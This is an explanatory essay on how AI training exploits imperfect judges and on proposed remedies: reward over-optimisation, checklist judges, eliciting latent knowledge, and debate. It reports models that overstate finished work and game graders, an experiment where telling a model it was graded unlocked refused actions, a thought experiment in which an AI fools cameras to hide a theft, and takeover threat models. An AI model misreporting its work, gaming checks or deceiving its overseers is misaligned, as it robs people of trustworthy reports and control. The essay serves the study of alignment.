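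A riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the effect on a single question. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which the small reward model scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, so the gold model is evidently an imperfect judge too. These curves measure the loss from imitating a judge badly, but not any loss from the judge's own mistakes, which Wen and colleagues measured.

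Aouad and colleagues, reviewing later work, note that the same rise and fall appears when developers train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. Gao and his co-authors also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

### Checklists and AI judges

Many developers now train models using checklists, or rubrics, like the doctors' criteria in HealthBench. An AI judge marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. A checklist is easier to inspect than one overall score, but the reward can still be wrong if the judge marks items incorrectly or the list leaves out something that matters.

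In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, trained models on medical and scientific checklists, using the inexpensive GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they had both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much, mark the same answers to a separate set of test questions.

On the medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72 per cent. The answers were worse at step 600 than at step 240, even though the training judge scored them higher. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from a peak of 67.5 per cent to about 46 per cent.

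A constant difference in strictness between two judges would not make one score fall while the other rises. The curves alone cannot rule out that the stronger judge became less accurate as the answers changed. However, the model's answers also became more uniform and formulaic, as one would expect if it had found shortcuts. Many checklists contain general items such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy every time by opening with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a training judge with a panel of three stronger judges, and traced the divergence between them both to the training judge's mistakes and to limitations of the checklists.

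Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the items at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. All answers to the same prompt are scored against the same shortened list, which keeps the comparison fair. If three items repeat one requirement, dropping each item independently with a 50 per cent chance removes all three only one time in eight, so a variant groups similar items and drops them together.

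In science, dropping half the items raised the stronger judge's average score for the largest model late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent. In medicine the gain was only 2 points, and the smallest model gained nothing at that setting. Scores still fell after their peak, by 16.4 points in science instead of 21.5. Dropout hardly changed the peaks themselves, so stopping training at the peak would have worked at least as well, but a developer who had only the weaker judge would not have known when to stop.

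Checklists can also be too long for a judge to apply consistently. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI judges on 500 conversations, using a simplified version of OpenAI's 57 rules for model behaviour. The judges applied each rule on its own and then all the rules together. For 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the judge, verdicts differed significantly between the two settings, and the judge was almost always more lenient with the full list.

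In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The AI replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. According to Liao and colleagues' summary for Princeton University, Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it considered that rule alone. They report that it found no violations when given the whole list of rules. The leniency also affected rules that OpenAI treats as most important, including one about staying within an agreed scope of action.

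A judge's overall verdict contradicted its separate verdicts on each rule in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent when there were 57. Some of this increase arises because more rules give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly reported a violation 2 per cent of the time on each rule, and these errors were independent, 57 separate checks would produce at least one false alarm in 68 per cent of conversations. The experiment has no correct verdicts to compare against, so it is unclear whether the separate verdicts are too strict or the overall one too lenient. But a developer who changes only the number of rules may change what the judge enforces without realising it.

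Telling the judges to go through every rule in turn made three of them more consistent and two less consistent. Training a judge for consistency and rewriting unclear rules helped more reliably.

### When the work is hard to check

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and, less severely, Opus 4.6 often skipped the harder parts of long, difficult projects and claimed to have finished. The models' reports listed everything they had done, sometimes with tick marks, and mentioned what was missing only briefly or not at all. On very hard tasks, the models often cheated without making that clear.

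Greenblatt also asked separate copies of the model to review the work. This helped in simple cases, but a persuasive report could convince the reviewer that the work was complete, occasionally even when he had told it to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Reviewers' ratings sometimes matched real progress surprisingly poorly, because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. Running many copies of an agent and keeping the one with the best review therefore risks selecting for cheating.

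He suspects the models learned this from poor grading of hard-to-check tasks in training. If a grader penalises a visible failure but overlooks an omission, skipping the difficult part earns a higher reward than attempting it and failing. He calls the result apparent-success-seeking. He thinks it comes from a jumble of habits that training happened to reward, rather than from a deliberate plan or a single goal.

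These are one person's observations, not measured rates, and Greenblatt says he uses the models in unusual ways, often at the limit of what they can do. Many people, especially at AI companies, believe current models do try to do what they should. Anthropic's published assessments of the two models gave him a much better impression than his own experience did. He attributes the difference partly to his kind of work and partly to the company relying too heavily on its own measurements. He also concedes that in many of his examples it is hard to tell a lack of honesty from a lack of ability.

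He gave a 70 per cent chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and a 45 per cent chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the result, which are the tasks where people most need a trustworthy report.

Christiano was much more pessimistic in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to the published version, one of Christiano's main arguments is that training produces models that pursue high scores and will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Christiano called the available fixes promising but partial, and said there was a high risk of AI taking over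 from humans within three years.

The argument's modest claim is that training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, including deception when deception works. The experiments with raters, simulated users and checklists all support this. The bolder claim is that a model comes to pursue high scores as a goal, in situations its training never covered. A more capable model with that goal might try to take control of the grading itself, which a model with only a collection of bad habits would be less likely to do.

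Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment that offers some support to both sides. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on other graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, and it did no worse than the ordinary model on safety tests that involved no grading. Its bad behaviour stayed within graded tasks but, worryingly, an instruction could turn almost anything into a graded task. When the researchers told the model that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do the things it had refused to do.

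### Do better judges solve the problem?

Better judgement helps. Wen and colleagues repeated their training with a reward for actual correctness instead of a reward that imitated human approval. The models gave more correct answers, and raters' approval of wrong answers rose much less. On the programming task, raters also became better at knowing when to be confident. The training method itself was therefore not the main cause of the deception.

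But giving raters more time may not be enough. The task-specific reward model in the reading experiment had learned from people who had no time limit, and training against it still raised approval of wrong answers from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. Those people may have made mistakes even without a deadline, or the reward model may have imitated them badly, and the experiment cannot show which.

Fresh ratings address the second possibility. Developers can stop training periodically, have people rate the model's new answers and train a new reward model on them. If $k$ such rounds each cover an equal part of the distance, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts a final gold score of

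$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Under these assumptions, four rounds move the peak four times as far out and make it four times as high. The prediction must eventually fail, because a model cannot improve without limit. New ratings also come from the same people, so they cannot correct a mistake that those people keep making.

Better checklists also help. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that over-optimisation fell substantially when checklists were written to distinguish between excellent answers, which are the ones optimisation mostly acts on. The Scale AI experiment is compatible with this finding, since many of its checklists contained general items that a model could satisfy without writing a better answer.

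Evidence about training models to be honest is more mixed. Greenblatt found that when he asked a model whether it had followed all his instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. He had not seen Anthropic's models tell a clear, deliberate lie. Asking directly is therefore a useful check that takes little effort, as long as models keep answering truthfully. But he also found that attempts to shape a model's character in training had not stopped it from overselling its work. Christiano expects RLHF to "probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

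The successful remedies also depended on a better source of judgement than the one they replaced or corrected. Wen and colleagues could reward correctness because untimed readers had established the answers to the reading questions and the benchmark had a full set of tests. Yang and colleagues could see their model getting worse because they had access to a stronger judge. Developers have no answer key for a plan to improve children's lives over 20 years, and a stronger AI judge would itself need checking. Some plans may be too complicated for even careful evaluators with plenty of time to judge correctly.

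## Plans the evaluator cannot follow: the SmartVault thought experiment

A patient expert can still approve a harmful plan if the evidence leaves out a crucial fact. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit Christiano founded, explores this problem through an imaginary building called the SmartVault. The building uses a vast array of sensors and moving parts to protect a diamond from even sophisticated burglars. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the equipment, so an AI system runs it.

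The system's predictor takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the diamond looks safe, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video this second model scores highest. People can follow a simple sequence, such as locking a door, but some sequences use so much equipment in such complicated ways that people can judge them only by the video.

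Suppose one sequence of actions stops the burglar, while another lets him take the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The two videos look the same and get the same score, so the search won't favor the first sequence. If the photograph makes the second video slightly clearer, the search will select the sequence that allows the theft.

The owner could install more cameras, including some that watch the others, and Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible. If one action sequence in a thousand fooled any given camera, and the cameras failed independently, only one in a trillion would fool four of them. But a sequence that altered the computer receiving all four pictures would fool all four at once, and a strong search might find it. Christiano and colleagues also think it is dangerous to depend on an endless contest between people's sensors and their own AI.

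The predictor must contain the missing fact in some form, because it has to take account of the photograph to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. If people could get an honest answer from the predictor to "Is the diamond still in the room?", they could reject the plan without understanding the trick. Getting such answers is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The knowledge is "latent" because it affects a model's calculations without appearing in its output.

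### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious method is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in words. Developers would train it on simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope it would also answer honestly in cases people can't follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies every point in space, the translator finds the diamond in that model and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the list of actions.

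Let $z$ be the predictor's internal picture of a situation, $T(z)$ the direct translator's answer, and $H(v)$ the conclusion a person would draw from the visible evidence $v$. If people labelled every training case correctly, then in every one of those cases

$$T(z) = H(v) = \text{the label},$$

so both reporters get a perfect score. They differ only where the evidence misleads people, and the training data leaves those cases out because nobody can label them reliably. Which reporter emerges then depends on something other than the data, such as which is easier for the network to learn.

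Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If the video misled the human labellers in 10 of 10,000 training cases, the direct translator's correct answers in those 10 would be marked wrong, while the simulator would reproduce the mistakes and score perfectly. Even if every label were correct, the two would only score equally.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves versions of both points. If an evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, any agent that performs optimally on the evaluator's feedback will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may still produce a simulator. The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't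 establish how likely dishonesty is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine how a model works inside. The proofs also assume that people and the model use the same variables to describe the world. A real predictor might have no variable that corresponds neatly to "diamond", which would make it hard even to define an honest answer.

### A better-informed labeller

One proposed fix is to get labels from someone who knows more than the video shows. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool colleagues who are watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses flaw 9. A watcher thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the watcher now gets this case wrong, but the direct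 translator gets it right.

The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a much more thorough watcher, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter can match the operator's labels, because the operator uses only tricks that people can understand. It fails when the AI's plan exploits something that no person knows, such as an unfamiliar effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. Teaching the operator more science, with AI assistants or debates between AI systems, postpones the failure, because a reporter could simulate the better-informed operator too and would fail on plans that depend on anything this operator doesn't know.

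Christiano and colleagues also tried to favour the direct translator by penalising reporters that use a lot of computing time. A human simulator has to reason about the whole scene as a person would, while a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But if the predictor's model of the scene has 10 trillion parts, translating it may take longer than imitating a person. They found this objection less decisive than their others because well-chosen training cases might force the simulator to do far more computation.

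"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" rejects a method as soon as it can describe one plausible way for the method to fail, because it seeks a solution that would work however capable AI becomes. A method that fails this test might still work on every system anyone builds. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

### Accessible and inaccessible information

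The SmartVault grew out of a more general idea Christiano set out in 2020. He called a fact accessible if people can get it from a model by checking or by transfer. Checking means testing the fact directly, possibly with the help of other accessible facts, and a single test during training is enough. Transfer means the simplest model that gives the checkable answers also gives answers people can't check. For example, if a model learned to predict tomorrow by simulating the physics accurately, the same simulation might also predict next month. Accessible information is everything people can reach by using these two routes repeatedly, in any combination, and all other information is inaccessible.

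Christiano offered pairs of questions in which the first seems accessible and the second may not be:

| Probably accessible | Possibly inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What will Alice say? | What is Alice thinking? |
| What does my financial statement show? | How much money do I really have? |
| What is on my computer screen? | Has someone broken into my computer? |
| Is this argument convincing? | Is it correct? |
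| What will happen tomorrow? | What will happen in a year? |

He was unsure about the last pair, because long-range predictions are accessible only if skill at short-range ones transfers to them.

A model's answers about inaccessible facts may still sound excellent. Christiano worried that training would teach a model to predict which answer would please its trainer instead of answering the question itself. The model could make that prediction using information it already has, whereas explaining what Alice is thinking would require extra machinery to put its representation of her mind into words.

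### Why an uncheckable goal could lose

Suppose plan A would gain its owner a lot of money and influence, and plan A* would gain as much but also lead to human flourishing. If people can check whether a plan gains resources but not whether it leads to flourishing, a search can find plan A but can't distinguish plan A* from plans that only look good. People who want good outcomes would then fall behind those who want only resources, even though a plan exists that would let them keep up.

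They could aim at measurable stand-ins instead. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, which means trying two versions of something and keeping the one that does better on an easily measured result. The company would damage everything its tests don't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, its research would stall and its regulators would turn against it. A competitor that took these things into account would soon overtake it.

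An AI system with a long-term goal of its own could pursue it using everything it knew about code, customers and regulators, without having to explain any of it. People who can direct their AI only by what they can check, like the company, would be at a disadvantage.

Christiano stresses that a search can aim at flourishing only if that particular quantity is accessible, whereas danger requires only that some long-term goal be accessible which gaining influence helps to achieve. If flourishing and 20 such goals each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being accessible, the chance that at least one of the 20 was accessible would be 88 per cent. The chances are probably not independent, because a model that transferred well to distant predictions might make many goals accessible at once, perhaps including flourishing. A goal can also be accessible without any system pursuing it.

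The argument's safest premise is that people care about inaccessible facts. Parents want their children to be happy, and would not be satisfied if their children only gave happy answers to a survey. An accessible measure might still be close enough for many purposes, and the argument weakens as these measures improve.

The claim that inaccessible information gives a large competitive advantage is less certain. The A/B-testing company is imaginary. METR's study of software maintainers suggests that judgement captures something valuable that tests miss, but it did not measure how much would be lost by ignoring that judgement. Such an advantage also matters only if someone deploys the more dangerous system, which laws or agreements might prevent. *Introduction to inaccessible information* suggests that developers might avoid the problem by finding a checkable property that guarantees acceptable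 behaviour, but adds that real checks might give only 99 per cent confidence, which is not very reassuring when the possible harm is enormous.

The remaining premise is that AI systems will come to pursue accessible long-term goals. Christiano's example was a model that learns to maximise its reward over 50 minutes and then starts maximising it over 50 years. Today's systems don't seem to do this. In *returning to arc* (2026), Christiano describes them as obsessively focused on their short-term goals, and says they would take over only if that helped with the immediate task. He fears that this could change without anyone noticing. A model that drifted towards a long-term goal would have a reason to behave well in every test, so training would reward the change. The claim that people would lose out to such systems depends on this conjecture about future AI, unlike the more limited claim that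 search will serve checkable goals better than flourishing.

### Would honest answers to modest questions be enough?

An appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests that people may need only narrow elicitation, which means getting honest answers from an AI to plain questions, such as whether the people on camera are real, alive and well. The AI may not need to tell anyone what a good future is. It also needn't answer correctly, or at all, in borderline cases, such as whether an object it assembled from atoms counts as a strawberry.

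The appendix sketches how such answers could define a goal. An AI considers many plans, each of which leads to a different version of its user tomorrow, such as one who has eaten or one who has missed a meal. Today's user picks the version she would most trust to decide for her, or someone else if she prefers. The AI predicts whom that person would pick in turn, and so on through a long chain of delegates. It then takes the action it predicts the last delegate would like best. The AI can't predict that person's opinions in detail, but it may not need to, because almost any future self would want it to have kept her safe, gained resources on her behalf and left the important decisions open.

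Small risks could add up along the chain. If each day's choice had a 0.1 per cent chance of going badly wrong, the chance of getting through ten years without such an error would be under 3 per cent. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, because what they choose today affects who they will be tomorrow. That is true, but people don't usually act today on a guess about what they will think at the end of the process.

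A clever opponent could also corrupt the chain without doing anything visibly wrong. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows a woman a ten-second advertisement and, after five years in which nothing looks suspicious, she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. The proposed defence is to compare her with the versions of herself who saw other, equally harmless-looking advertisements. Nearly all of them would dislike the paperclip outcome, so her decision should count for little. But, as the appendix notes, if most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, most possible versions of her would be mad, and the sane one would look like the anomaly. The AI would therefore also have to favour conditions similar to those in which people have lived before. The appendix presents this as a current best guess, with many complications expected.

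Narrow elicitation is attractive because it replaces an enormous question about value with questions about facts that people would recognise. But it still needs a direct translator for those facts. It also works mainly by putting decisions off, and some decisions can't be delayed. The appendix describes the chain for only one person, so somebody would have to combine the chains of people who want different things, which is the difficulty Oregon faced.

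### Design in place of search

Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, took Christiano's argument as a reason for people to rely less on search. In *Search versus design*, he describes design as building something from parts that each come with a simple and accurate explanation. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a new aircraft partly based on the manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works. A search keeps whatever scores well, and most things that score well have no parts with simple and accurate explanations.

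Flint's example is a neural network that has learned to sort lists of whole numbers. Even if it has passed every test, those tests only went up to some list length and some largest number, so he would not risk lives on its sorting the next list correctly. A programmer can check each step of an ordinary sorting program and see why it works for lists of any length. Flint proposes automating design so that, like search, it improves with more computing power.

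Christiano agreed that design had worked well in other fields, but replied that search was badly outperforming it in AI. He saw "design" as almost a synonym for finding some way to do a thing, and thought AI had no record of competitive designs to learn from. He was more hopeful about a future in which AI systems did the designing. Other participants pointed out that design and search can be mixed. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, combines a search procedure that people designed with a network that learned by playing. Even a system that people understood completely would become less transparent once it learned from reading a book.

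Part of Flint's proposal has come true, since AI systems now write working programs that people can read piece by piece. However, training by search produced those systems. Design helps less with plans whose rules are easy to understand but whose effects are uncertain, such as a childcare subsidy.

### Experiments on hidden knowledge

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) reports that ELK made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on existing models. An early attempt, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), set up tasks where a model predicts several measurements and researchers must tell real results from tampered ones. More experiments have followed.

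In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) created a small version of the problem. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, to recover the true bit from conversations with allies. In those conversations the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the probe could have learned to detect either.

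The test was whether the probe also worked in conversations with rivals. Its score was the probability that it rated a random case with bit 1 above a random case with bit 0, so guessing would score 0.5. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to deceive rivals every time, the probe scored 0.006 at the model's final layer. It ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards, as a probe that tracked the expected answer would. A probe trained on labelled conversations of both kinds scored 1.000, so the true bit could still be recovered from the model's activations.

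In another comparison, two probes of Llama-3.1-8B both scored perfectly on conversations with allies, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Their perfect training results did not show which probe would track the truth. The successful remedy needed correct labels for the deceptive cases, which the SmartVault's owner does not have. It also used about twice as many training examples. And because the model's instructions stated the secret bit, the probe may only have found a stored copy of it.

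Some methods try to do without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that such a method matched or exceeded human supervision on various tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue that the usual tests are too easy, because truth is often the most noticeable difference between the answers. They gave a model pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that some character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Methods for picking out the correct solution then did worse, whether they used no labels or learned from labelled examples of an easier task. When the task was to judge the accuracy of politicians' statements, most methods picked up political leaning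 instead. Combining methods helped somewhat, but none was reliable.

This matters for questions that people can't answer, because a model may represent what people believe more prominently than what is true. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a related weakness. Probes trained on one ordinary type of true and false statement worked on other types, but did poorly on flattering lies and on statements from a model told to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the types worked well on all of them, but again somebody had to label the difficult ones.

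Researchers have had more success when they know what they are looking for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective techniques involved writing the opening words of a reply and letting the model continue, which often revealed the secret. But the researchers had planted a fact that people understand, so they could tell when they had found it.

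*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is, and then asking it to behave as though the evaluator were ideal. This depends on what the model learns from real evaluators transferring to a hypothetical ideal one.

### The Alignment Research Center's current bet

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works on the broader problem of predicting what a neural network will do from its internal workings. Ordinary tests can easily miss rare disasters. If a model caused a catastrophe in one conversation in ten million, a million random test conversations would have a 90 per cent chance of including none. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account, describes a plan to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the model's structure and then train the model to reduce that estimate.

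The work is organised around the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that for any type of network, some method of analysing the weights can estimate average behaviour at least as well as running the network on sample inputs, with the same amount of computation. The conjecture concerns typical networks with random weights, and ARC has a method that beats sampling for a simple type. Trained networks are harder because the method must account for the structure that training gives them, and ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this. The part of the programme closest to the SmartVault, detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold because nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

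Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has an explanation, but sees less than a 50 per cent chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent. He thinks this is worth attempting because he sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

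Even if the estimates worked, ARC would still need to specify what counts as good. The researcher's preferred answer resembles narrow elicitation. The AI would help its user stay safe and learn about the world, leave hard questions to the user's future self, and avoid influencing that future self's verdict. ARC has spent very little time on this problem recently, and the researcher considers it the most neglected part of the agenda.

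## Helping a weaker judge: debate between AI systems

The owner of the SmartVault might do better with a second AI system that knows as much as the first and is rewarded for finding flaws in its plans. The second system would then have a reason to mention the photograph in front of the camera. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a training method. Two AI systems, which can be copies of one model, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most useful true things. One system wins exactly what the other loses, and training strengthens the behavior that wins. Once trained, the system can answer questions without a debate.

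Suppose a judge with time to read one page wants to know whether a 1,000-page contract lets a supplier raise its prices. Alice, the first debater, says that prices are fixed for ten years. Bob disagrees and quotes a clause on page 612 that allows a rise every January. That clause defeats Alice's answer, however many other pages support it, unless she can rebut it, perhaps by quoting an amendment on page 940 that deletes the clause. Bob then loses unless he can find something wrong with the amendment. The judge reads only the last disputed passage and decides whether it means what one of the debaters says.

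A complete argument would cover every clause and every exception. A debate follows a single line of argument, and a debater who switches to another line loses. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go. A beginner cannot tell whether a professional's opening move was good, but can count the score after another professional has done everything possible to exploit any weakness in it. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Neither debater has to lie, since both may give the same answer.

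### How far a limited judge can reach

When no single quotation can settle a question, debaters can still narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are below 500. If she gives the correct figure, 95, her claim implies that there are 75 in the upper half, where there are only 73, so Bob disputes that half. They repeat this step, and after about ten halvings they disagree about one number, which the judge checks to see if it is prime. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the debate would take about 200 rounds, although nobody could count all the primes in that range.

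Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem. Replace the judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question $q$. Alice can win if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until $H$ accepts. With only one statement from Alice, such a judge can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If the number of statements may grow polynomially too, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs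 to inspect very little of the debate. The limit on inspections grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so squaring the size only doubles the limit.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge is right about the final question. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy, not a prediction. They worry that people may believe whatever they want to believe, and suggest training judges or using several of them.

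Their own experiment used handwritten digits. Two players could see the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them. The liar could pick misleading pixels but could not change their colour, just as Bob could not rewrite the contract.

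### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob can win the argument about primes only if he knows which half contains the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe what happens when a debater doesn't know where the mistake is. They had been running debates between people on physics problems, and had found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, if an AI debater used ambiguous wording to evade a challenge, its opponent could question a saved copy of it that did not know how the debate had continued. They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments.

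Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X either. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could always tell which one was false could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, and nobody knows how to do that for a number this large.

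The judge can't just side with whoever says that, because a dishonest debater can say it about a sound argument. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 90 per cent chance of missing the error, and would then have found nothing to distinguish the argument from a sound one.

Barnes and Christiano admit that people could learn to spot the RSA trick, but the two researchers could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then builds on that claim and repeats. Eventually the debater has a stock of plausible false claims from which almost anything follows.

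The two researchers decided that their earlier hopes for debate had been "overly optimistic". An expert can be justifiably 90 per cent sure of something without being able to break the reasons into steps that a layperson can check, because some of that confidence comes from experience. Much of what an experienced official knows about childcare policy probably can't be broken down this way.

### Two theoretical repairs

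Requiring a debater to write out its whole argument can keep it from hiding a flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, prove that under this rule an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One debater can point to a bad step in the other's written argument, so the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. If an AI system drafted a law or a contract, a person would need to look at only a fixed number of its sentences.

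However, the written steps must be ones that careful people could check, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument written this way can be far longer than the reasoning the AI itself needs. If its length grew with the square of the length of the AI's reasoning, 10,000 steps would become 100 million.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what Bob has to do to avoid writing everything out. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question a person can answer.

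Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his estimate is off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so hiding the flaw gains her almost nothing, and Bob no longer has to find it.

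This protection has a price, because Bob can also cast doubt on a true argument by giving many of its subclaims slightly low probabilities. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then for some modest number $\rho$ it must hold that

$$\Pr[\text{conclusion wrong}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works. If two thirds of them do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. A plan that succeeds only if ten separate things all go right has a $\rho$ of 10. The difference grows quickly with repeated splitting. With five levels below the original claim, the reward the theorem guarantees to an honest Alice is about one part in 4,000 when $\rho$ is 4 and one part in a million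 when it is 10, which might be too small to detect in noisy training.

Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim she uses, and each split must produce only a few subclaims, because Bob's work grows exponentially with their number. The result also assumes that training finds the game's equilibrium and that the person's final answer is correct. When a true argument has no stable version, the method rejects it, which is safe but unhelpful. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the paper's earlier definition of stability.

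### Experiments with people and models as judges

To test debate, researchers need debaters who know more than the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debaters, but not the judge, read a science-fiction story. Two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about the story, over three rounds of at most 150 words each. They could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. For comparison, the team tried consultancy, in which one model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions.

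| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

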